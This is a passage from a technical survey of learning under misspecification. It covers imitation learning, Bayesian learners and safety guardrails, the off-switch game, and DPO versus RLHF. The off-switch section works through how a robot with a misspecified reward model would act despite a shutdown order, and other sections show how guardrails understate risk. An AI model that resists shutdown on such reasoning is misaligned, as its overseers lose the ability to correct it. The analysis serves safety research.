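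An imitator that cannot copy everything has to make some mistakes, and recordings of good driving, for example, do not show which mistakes cause crashes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that the learner therefore has to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes are harmful. It also proves that the learner benefits from practising in situations that good policies it can represent would encounter, since it may be unable to follow the demonstrator's path.

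Asking the demonstrator for advice in situations the learner has reached by its own actions can also reduce the capacity the learner needs. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this, OVI, whose learner only needs to represent the demonstrator's *value function*, which is the total reward to expect if the demonstrator takes over after a given action. This can be much simpler than the demonstrator's behaviour. If a driver chooses between two equally good routes by an elaborate private rule, the learner can ignore the rule. The paper also proves that no method working only from recordings can match this under the same assumption, because the data it needs must grow with the number of possible situations or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class.

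OVI was compared in simulated control tasks with behaviour cloning, an interactive method that copies actions, and a value-based method that uses only recordings. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the demonstrator's. However, the proven bound on the number of questions to the demonstrator grows with the fifth power of H, so the method requires less capacity but still depends on length.

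Robots that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, can do worse than any of the bounds above suggest. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system it controls is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid this.

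## Bayesian learners whose hypotheses leave out the truth

Maximum likelihood picks one hypothesis from the class, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps them all and gives each a weight. The starting weights are the *prior*. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*, and the learner predicts by using them to take a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

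Several proposals for safe AI rely on this procedure, since a learner that measures its own uncertainty could avoid risky actions. Nearly all their guarantees assume that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, the Bayesian version of realizability.

### What updating promises

Suppose a learner records the outcomes of a long series of similar actions, each with an independent 50% chance of causing harm. The learner considers harm rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and starts with equal weights. After 1,000 observations, 500 of them harmful, the odds in favour of 0.5 are about e^87 against 0.3 and e^223 against 0.8. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1 if the observations are independent, the theories are distinct and countable, and the true theory has a positive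 prior weight.

A weaker guarantee holds even when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the learner gives the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the series runs. With three equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

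*Solomonoff induction* is the unbounded ideal of this kind of learning. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the data, and an n-bit program gets a weight of about 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. The total loss of Solomonoff induction is at most about 693 nats higher than that of any predictor a 1,000-bit program can express. *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these beliefs. No computer can run either exactly.

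Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the loss bound holds even if the world is not computable, so Solomonoff induction still predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. But the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is in its hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables or causes may be wrong.

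### Learners inside the world they model

A learner that runs on a real computer cannot include every computable world among its hypotheses. For any computable predictor of a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a machine that runs the predictor and outputs whichever digit was assigned the lower probability. The machine's output is a computable world, yet the predictor has a loss of at least ln 2 on every digit. If the predictor were a Bayesian learner with this world in its class, the loss bound would cap its total loss at a finite number, so the world must be missing from its class.

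Such worlds can arise when a learner's predictions affect what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who must draw a road's final route while the builders read the map and build to prove it wrong. Size is another obstacle, because an agent that modelled its world in every detail would have to include a model of itself as large as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent.

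Even AIXI's hypotheses leave out the truth when another AIXI shares its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that AIXI is not itself in the class of environments it considers. The theorems that assume realizability therefore don't apply in that case.

### A harm rate that no hypothesis matches

Now remove 0.5 from the learner's list, leaving 0.3 and 0.8 with equal prior weights. The true rate is still 0.5. Each harmful action multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each harmless one multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A pair with one of each multiplies them by 1.3125. After 500 such pairs, the odds are

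1.3125^500 ≈ e^136

or about 10^59 to 1. The learner is practically certain that the harm rate is 0.3, and a rule that blocks actions with a harm probability above 40% would let all of these actions through.

The hypothesis with the lower KL divergence from the truth ends up with most of the probability. The divergence is 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8, and the difference of 0.136 per observation gives the exponent of 136 over 1,000 observations. The loss bound still holds, because the learner's total loss is at most ln 2 above that of the 0.3 hypothesis. But that hypothesis's loss over the 1,000 observations is 87 nats higher than the true rate's, and this gap keeps growing.

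If the two hypotheses were 0.3 and 0.7, they would be equally far from the truth, and chance would determine which one the learner favored. After 10,000 observations, the numbers of harmful and harmless actions typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around e^85 in favor of one hypothesis. Because the difference keeps changing sign, the learner alternates forever between near-certainty in one wrong rate and near-certainty in the other.

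Jewson (2026) reviews the general theory in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under regularity conditions, the posterior narrows around the parameter with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, and collecting more data does not generally repair the misspecification. The width of the posterior also becomes unreliable. An interval that holds 95% of the posterior weight contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments if the model is correct and there is plenty of data, but if the model is wrong, it may contain even the best available parameter less often than that.

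### A posterior that misses the best hypothesis

The harm-rate learner at least finds the better of its two hypotheses. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; journal version 2017) found that a Bayesian learner can fail to do even that on an ordinary regression problem.

In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides how each data point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus random noise. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x, so the problem is misspecified. The class still contains the correct curve, a flat line at zero. That line with the right average variance is the best member by both KL divergence and squared error, and the prior gives it substantial weight.

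With 100 data points, the posterior overfitted badly. In the paper's main experiments, which use many independent input features instead of powers of x, the posterior put most of its weight on increasingly complex models as the data grew. The points at zero cause the overfitting, even though they lie exactly on the correct curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner only on the other points, it performed very well.

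This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, which can have a lower log loss than any single hypothesis. Many wiggly curves can agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture plausibly gives narrow predictions near zero and wide ones elsewhere, which matches the real pattern of noise better than a flat line with constant variance. The learner therefore does well on log loss but poorly on squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen write that standard Bayes is "just fine" for someone who cares only about log loss.

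They demonstrated this by simulation rather than proof. Grünwald and Langford had already given a proof for a more artificial classification problem in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*. They answer the objection that Bayesian inference wasn't designed for misspecified problems by pointing out that people use it on such problems all the time, because they rarely know how the noise in their data arises.

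Misspecification does seem to be the cause. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, study density estimation when the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. They know of only one example in which the posterior then fails to converge to the true density. They prove that, in a broad class of models, such a failure requires a prior tailored to the unknown truth.

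Evidence from neural networks is less direct. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested common methods for approximating a posterior over a network's weights and found that they updated inconsistently and lost information from old data when new data arrived. A network that engineers call Bayesian may therefore lack the guarantees even when its hypotheses include the truth. *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?* investigates why networks often predict better with an artificially sharpened posterior than with the exact one. Neither paper replicates the regression failure, and Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for that failure flattens the posterior instead of sharpening it.

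### A guardrail that bounds the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of an AI system's action before allowing it. Averaging over theories could underestimate a danger that only the true theory predicts, so they look for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. Their main rule ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. The risk estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

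If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory and never understates the risk, even if the data are not independent. For example, with three equally weighted hypotheses and δ = 5%, any α below 0.0167 is small enough.

The paper states that its bounds depend on "the unknown true theory having nonzero prior weight". If the only hypotheses are harm rates of 0.3 and 0.8, and neither is true, the rule with α = 0.01 typically keeps both for about the first 34 observations. During that time the guardrail reports a risk of 0.8, which is too high but safe. The rule then drops 0.8, and the guardrail reports 0.3 from then on. Keeping 0.8 for 1,000 observations would require an α of about 10^(−59), and α would have to shrink further as the data grew.

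Bengio and colleagues note that when the hypotheses leave out the truth, the posterior for independent data still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The guardrail then bounds the risk according to those theories, which may be lower than the real risk. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing a single theory that correctly models everything, perhaps by using partial explanations.

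Their experiment does not test this weakness, because the learner's 1,024 possible reward vectors always included the true one. The agent chose among ten actions, and the episode ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a threshold. Even with the true vector included, α was hard to set. A very small α led the guardrail to reject almost every action, while a large one usually led it to understate the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

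### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI programme, introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), applies Bayesian prediction on a much larger scale. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in natural language. Its training data present most text as a person's claim rather than as fact, and its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

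One of the paper's requirements is a "realizable model class", meaning that at least one of the hypotheses is a correct causal model of the world. The paper argues that this requirement is met because the hypotheses include programs of unrestricted length, which can express every known scientific theory. This argument is reasonable for the ideal posterior, but computing that posterior exactly is intractable, so a neural network has to approximate it. Limited capacity is then a problem for the network instead of the hypotheses.

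The paper makes two further assumptions for this step. The training objective must have the posterior as its only minimum among all possible assignments of probabilities to queries, and the trained predictor must converge to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive. An unrestricted learner could meet both conditions by answering each query separately, but training a network of fixed size may leave errors on some queries in order to reduce errors on others. Convergence can then fail however long training lasts. The paper requires safety-relevant queries to receive a minimum share of the training weight, which increases the penalty for errors on them but does not limit the errors that remain.

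The main safety theorem does not need convergence. It groups predictors by their training loss and proves that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot could cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

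The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Limited capacity is a reason to expect a network's errors in different situations to be dependent. At the extreme, a network that could not tell the 10,000 situations apart would make the same error in all of them, and the chance would be 1% again. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful patterns of error are also common ones.

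The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates instead of the true probabilities. A predictor that reported a harm rate of 0.3 in the earlier example would match its posterior, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) would call it honest, since their definition of honesty "allows for fallibility". They leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. Their argument about incentives is less affected by misspecification. If training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, it creates no direct incentive for the predictor to coordinate its errors, whether or not the truth is in the class.

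### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses a similar idea to make imitation safer than behaviour cloning. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and selects the plausible ones with the same α rule. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

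"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" proves that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting remain unlikely with the imitator acting, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare. It assumes that "the demonstrator's policy belongs to some known countable class of possibilities". That class could be every program that runs in linear time, which is broad, but a human demonstrator might not be equivalent to any such program.

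In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each client, each restaurant feature, such as a Michelin star, appears with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator has 531,441 models, which cover every combination of these probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

Suppose instead that the agent chose a starred restaurant for one client 5/6 of the time. The first restaurant without a star would rule out the hypothesis that this probability is 1, and the posterior would then settle on 2/3. With the example's α of 10^(−14), the imitator would drop the alternative of 1/3 after about 70 of the agent's recommendations and stop asking for help with this feature. It would then choose restaurants without a star twice as often as the agent does. Ten of them in a row would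 be about 1,000 times as likely from the imitator as from the agent, so the bound on unlikely events would fail. The imitator would still predict the agent's choices almost as well as the best model in its class.

### A robot that is uncertain about its goal

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a robot and a person work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The off-switch game, introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, shows why uncertainty about the reward could lead a robot to accept being shut down. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its plan being worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, and so does switching itself off. If the robot waits, a person who knows the plan's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 5.

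This depends on which rewards the robot considers possible. Suppose the plan's true value is −10 because it would destroy something that the robot's reward model has no term for. The robot considers only +2 and +10, which it thinks are equally likely. Both values are positive, so it would treat any order to stop as a mistake. If it thinks people make such mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 and acting is worth 6. The robot therefore acts, and an order to stop would not change its estimate.

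Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which errors in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The incentive depends on the assumption that the robot can learn something from such a command about which actions are valuable, and Carey writes that this assumption "is not robust to model mis-specification". Carey recommends looking for systems that obey under weaker conditions, such as one small, verified module working correctly.

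Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had examined the same trade-off in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They showed that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. They also analysed how the inferring robot's performance degrades when it has the wrong model of what people care about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

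### Tempering, catch-all hypotheses and sets of distributions

One response to misspecification is to learn more slowly. A *tempered posterior* raises the probability of each observation to a power η below 1 before updating. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method sets η from the data. In the polynomial experiment it set η to about 0.4, and the predictions recovered. But tempering helps only if the class contains a good hypothesis. In the harm-rate example, an η of 0.1 reduces the odds after 1,000 observations from e^136 to about e^14, and the learner still settles on 0.3.

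Jewson also describes *generalised posteriors*, which replace log loss with another loss and so let designers choose which way a misspecified learner errs. If the harm-rate learner counted every harmful action twice, it would settle on 0.8 and overstate the danger instead. But designers would need to know which errors matter most, and the learner would still be certain of a wrong rate.

A *catch-all hypothesis* reserves some prior weight for the possibility that every specific hypothesis is wrong. It must assign the data a probability to be updated, so "something else" is too vague to serve as one. For the harm-rate learner, the catch-all could treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, the odds in its favor over 0.3 would be about e^71 after 1,000 observations, and the learner would estimate a rate near 0.5. However, adding this hypothesis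 only enlarges the class, which can still leave out the truth. If harm followed exactly every second action, the learner would still predict a probability of about 0.5 each time, including just before certain harm.

A catch-all hypothesis can work well without being accurate if it changes the right decision. Suppose the robot with the off switch assigned a 10% probability to its plan being worth −10 for some unknown reason. Waiting would then be worth about 5.1 and acting 4.4, so the robot would wait. If the person told it to stop, its estimate of the plan's value would fall to about −5, and it would obey.

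*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, defines a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might require every second digit of a sequence to be zero and place no restriction on the others, even if they come from a machine too complex for the agent to model.

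One hypothesis about the harm rate might be "between 0.2 and 0.6" and another "between 0.6 and 0.9". The first contains the true rate of 0.5, and an agent that adopted it would plan for 0.6, the worst case in that range. The truth still has to lie in one of the sets. A set of every distribution always contains the truth, but its worst case is certain harm from every action, so it gives the agent no way to choose between actions.

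## Why direct preference optimisation stops matching RLHF

Like the robot in the off-switch game, developers of language models have to infer what people want. Much of their evidence comes from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. They then train the language model, called the *policy*, to write responses that score well. The second stage takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune, because the policy has to keep generating new responses while it learns.

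*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a way to train the policy on the comparisons in one supervised step, without a separate reward model. It proved that this method, DPO, has the same optimum as RLHF. The proof assumes a *tabular* policy class, which can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Real language models share their weights across prompts and responses, so they cannot do this.

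### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a given prompt has a reward r(y), and that

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards differ by 1, people pick the better response 73% of the time. If they differ by 2, the figure is 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

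RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the model before preference training, and KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over responses from π. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and a larger β keeps them closer.

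Now define a new policy by

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one with the lowest KL(π, π\*). That divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore

π = π\*

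This step requires a tabular policy class. Rafailov and colleagues state the condition in an appendix, where they optimise over "a general non-parametric policy class". If the class does not contain π\*, the best policy is the member with the lowest KL(π, π\*), and in general no simple formula connects that policy to the reward.

The remaining steps are algebra. Solving the definition of π\* for the reward gives

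r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term with Z cancels, and the probability of each human choice depends only on π\* and π_ref. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π\* and fits it by maximum likelihood. For a comparison in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−ln σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)), where r̂(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

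Here r̂ is the policy's *implicit reward*, and the loss is the log loss for predicting which response a person will pick. With a tabular policy and unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward within each pair equals the difference in true reward, which happens at π = π\*.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the mismatch to the reference policy instead. Their theorem is that the two methods are equivalent if and only if π\* gives the higher probability to the preferred response in every pair. But the derivation does not use that condition. Suppose the reference policy writes the better of two responses 10% of the time, the rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum then writes the better response 23% of the time. DPO's expected loss is lowest when the implicit rewards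 differ by 1, which also gives 23%. Both methods leave the policy favouring the worse response, so Yang and colleagues have identified a weakness of the KL penalty, which the methods share.

### DPO as a projection

With a restricted policy class, only some implicit rewards are possible. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward is not one of them. The expected DPO loss equals a constant plus

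Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true choice probability, predicted choice probability)

with one term for each pair of responses, where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared that pair. DPO therefore picks the expressible reward that is closest to the true one, and the comparison counts decide what "closest" means. Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the surface of rewards that the policy class can express.

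In the example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3.

Let β = 10. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are 10θ, −10θ and 0. The true rewards of responses 1 and 3 differ by 1, so DPO sets 10θ = 1, or θ = 0.1. This fits the common comparison perfectly but gives response 2, the best of the three, the lowest implicit reward. The trained policy implies an 88% probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2, but the true probability is 27%.

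| Training | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1 against 3 | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 2 against 3 | −0.200 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
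| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 2.018 | 2.009 |
| Either method with a tabular policy | none | 0.332, 0.367, 0.301 | 2.067 | 2.033 |

In the second row, the DPO policy assigns the same three probabilities as the tabular policy, but each to the wrong response. Training has made the policy worse than it was at the start, even though the data were unlimited and the loss was minimised exactly.

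In the third row, where people mostly compare responses 2 and 3, DPO moves θ in the right direction but so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 instead make up more than about 65% of the data, and the other two pairs split the rest equally, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction. These proportions would not matter for a tabular policy.

RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the expected reward in any class that contains the reference policy. The reference policy has an expected reward of 2 and its penalty is zero, so any policy that does better on the full objective must have an expected reward above 2.

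Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a β large enough to keep the policy so close to the reference that its implicit rewards are almost linear in the weights. That analysis may not apply at β = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, but this example works at any β. At 0.1, the DPO policy produces response 1 more than 99.9% of the time, for a reward just under 2, while the RLHF policy nearly always produces response 2, for a reward close to 3.

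### Which pairs each method fits

A calculation by Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, helps to explain the difference. Improving the RLHF objective by a small step is equivalent, up to scale, to reducing the average of

[(r(y) − r(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))]²

over pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. So RLHF also fits the implicit rewards to the true ones. But it weights each pair by how often the policy would write those two responses, whereas DPO weights it by how often people compared them.

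In the three-response example, the reference policy writes all three pairs equally often. The squared error is then proportional to

(10θ − 1)² + (10θ + 2)² + (20θ + 1)²

which is lowest at θ = −0.05, close to the exact RLHF answer of −0.053. DPO with equal numbers of comparisons gives −0.043. The remaining difference arises mainly because DPO fits the probabilities of people's choices, which change little once the gap between two rewards is large.

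### Adding auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified method that uses the same comparisons but is meant to reach the RLHF policy. It makes use of the fact that a restricted policy cannot respond to every feature of the reward. In the example, θ can only make response 1 more likely by making response 2 less likely, and vice versa. Near the reference policy, raising the rewards of both by the same amount therefore has almost no effect on how RLHF changes θ.

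AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response:

−ln σ(r̂(y₁) + δ(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − δ(y₂))

Training adjusts the policy's weights and the δ values together, under the constraint that

average of δ(y) · ∇ln π_ref(y) = 0

The average is over responses from the reference policy, and ∇ln π_ref(y) is the vector of rates at which the log-probability of y changes with each weight. The constraint allows only changes to the reward that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged, to a first approximation. Without this constraint, the δ values could fit all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing.

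For the three responses, the constraint reduces to δ(1) = δ(2). Setting both to 1.5, δ(3) to 0 and θ to −0.05 gives total rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which have the same differences as the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. These total rewards fit every comparison, so the proportions no longer matter, as long as some comparisons involve response 2.

AuxDPO matches RLHF only approximately away from the reference policy. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and RLHF gives about −1.

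Large networks usually have far more weights than the dataset has responses. If the lists of slopes for those responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on the dataset, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch and keep the δ values from shrinking to zero. They report better results than DPO on language models, but these changes make it harder to attribute the improvement to the mechanism in the theory.

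### When each method wins

RLHF can also fall short, because its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and direct preference optimisation when the reward model class, the policy class, or both are too limited. They assume exact training and unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy. They score each method by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

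| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π\*** | Both methods find π\* | DPO finds π\*; RLHF may do worse |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse | Either can win |

Another set of three responses, with rewards 1, 1 and 0, covers both mixed cases. The policy has the same single weight as before, and β = 0.1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely than the bad response 3, but response 2 less likely than response 3. For DPO these effects balance at θ = 0, so the policy stays at the reference, where its KL-penalised reward is 0.67. RLHF can concentrate on response 1, which raises this reward to 0.89.

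This time the policy is tabular and the restriction is on the reward model, which must score response 3 halfway between the other two. The best fit to the comparisons gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has no difference in reward to optimise and stays at 0.67. DPO reaches the optimum of 0.96.

DPO's trouble comes partly from which pairs people compare, but it can persist even in *online DPO*, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. Shi and colleagues show this in an example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1, and θ kept between −2 and 2. Even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO close to RLHF, online DPO stays at the reference policy, with an expected reward of 8, while RLHF reaches about 10.6. The scheme relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones.

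RLHF and DPO give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward differences. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, RLHF's advantage comes from having a better reward model. If that reward model could only produce scores of the form 10θ, −10θ and 0, fitting it to the same comparisons would give the responses scores of 1, −1 and 0, and RLHF would end at θ = 0.1, as DPO does.

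Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO in this situation. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same limits on θ, online DPO reaches an expected reward of 21.0, while the other two reach about 15.8.

When neither the reward class nor the policy class can represent its target, the method with the richer class does not always perform better. In one construction, RLHF has the richer reward class but learns a reward that rates two responses above the third by 2, when the true difference is 1. It then moves the policy further from the reference than the true reward justifies. The resulting loss is only about 0.000005, so the construction shows that RLHF can perform worse in this way but gives no reason to expect a large effect.

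Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time and must account for how each choice will affect the final reward. For example, a reward model could check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a policy would have to find a factor before writing its first digit.

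The same difference can make DPO need more data even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues prove this for a two-token task where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like (k ln d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n.

However, developers often make the reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO outperformed RLHF in some of Rafailov and colleagues' original tests. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the film review test DPO also beat a version of RLHF that used the true reward. With the true reward, perfectly optimised RLHF could not lose, so imperfect reinforcement learning probably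 explains at least part of the result.

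## Whether low preference loss guarantees correct rankings

RLHF's reward model and DPO's policy both learn from comparisons by minimising the average logistic loss, φ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the response people preferred minus the other's score. For DPO, the score is the implicit reward. The obvious test of the scores is the *pairwise ranking error*, the share of comparisons in which the scores put the two responses in the wrong order.

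Ranking two responses is a two-label classification problem, so the logistic loss is again a surrogate for an error rate. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that for some restricted hypothesis classes, no useful H-consistency bound connects the loss to the error rate. The theorem is correct but covers less than the abstract suggests.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a class H of scoring functions with three properties:

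- H is *regular*: for any prompt and any two responses, H contains functions that put them in either order.
- H is *equicontinuous*: for any ε above zero, however small, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. (The textbook definition is stricter.)
- H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0. In DPO this is the reference policy, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere.

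Suppose an H-consistency bound holds for every function in H and every distribution of comparisons. The bound uses a function Γ to convert excess loss into a limit on excess ranking error. If Γ is non-decreasing and continuous at 0, then Γ(t) ≥ 1 for every t ≥ 0. Ranking error never exceeds 1, so the bound does not restrict it.

To prove this, pick an ε and take the two responses that equicontinuity supplies. Suppose every comparison is between these two, and people always prefer the one listed second. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero. Some function in H ranks the pair correctly, so the best-in-class ranking error is 0. The zero function gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a preference for the response listed first, so its ranking error is 1.

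The zero function's loss is φ(0) = 0.693. No function in H separates the responses by ε, so none has a loss below φ(ε), which is 0.688 when ε = 0.01. The zero function's excess loss is therefore at most 0.005, but its excess ranking error is 1, so Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. Taking ε closer to 0 gives the same bound on Γ at arbitrarily small excess losses. Because Γ never decreases and is continuous at 0, it is at least 1 everywhere.

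### Pairs that the class can barely separate

In an earlier example, the class had scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and the hinge loss had the bound Γ(s) = 2s. If scores are capped at ±c, the bound is s/c. Equicontinuity makes the effective cap arbitrarily small for some pairs, so no single slope works for all pairs.

The distribution used in the proof therefore depends on both the class and ε. For any one of these distributions, a small enough excess loss guarantees the right order, and an exact minimiser of the loss ranks the pair correctly. The theorem rules out a uniform guarantee for functions that come close to the minimum, but it does not show that minimising the loss produces wrong rankings.

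Exact minimisation can also fail, but for a different reason. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, as w × number of sentences. In 80% of comparisons the preferred response is one sentence longer, and in the other 20% it is ten sentences shorter. This has the same structure as the two-input classification example, so minimising the loss gives a negative w, which misranks 80% of comparisons, while any positive w misranks only 20%. The two kinds of comparison share a weight here, whereas the theorem's proof uses a single pair.

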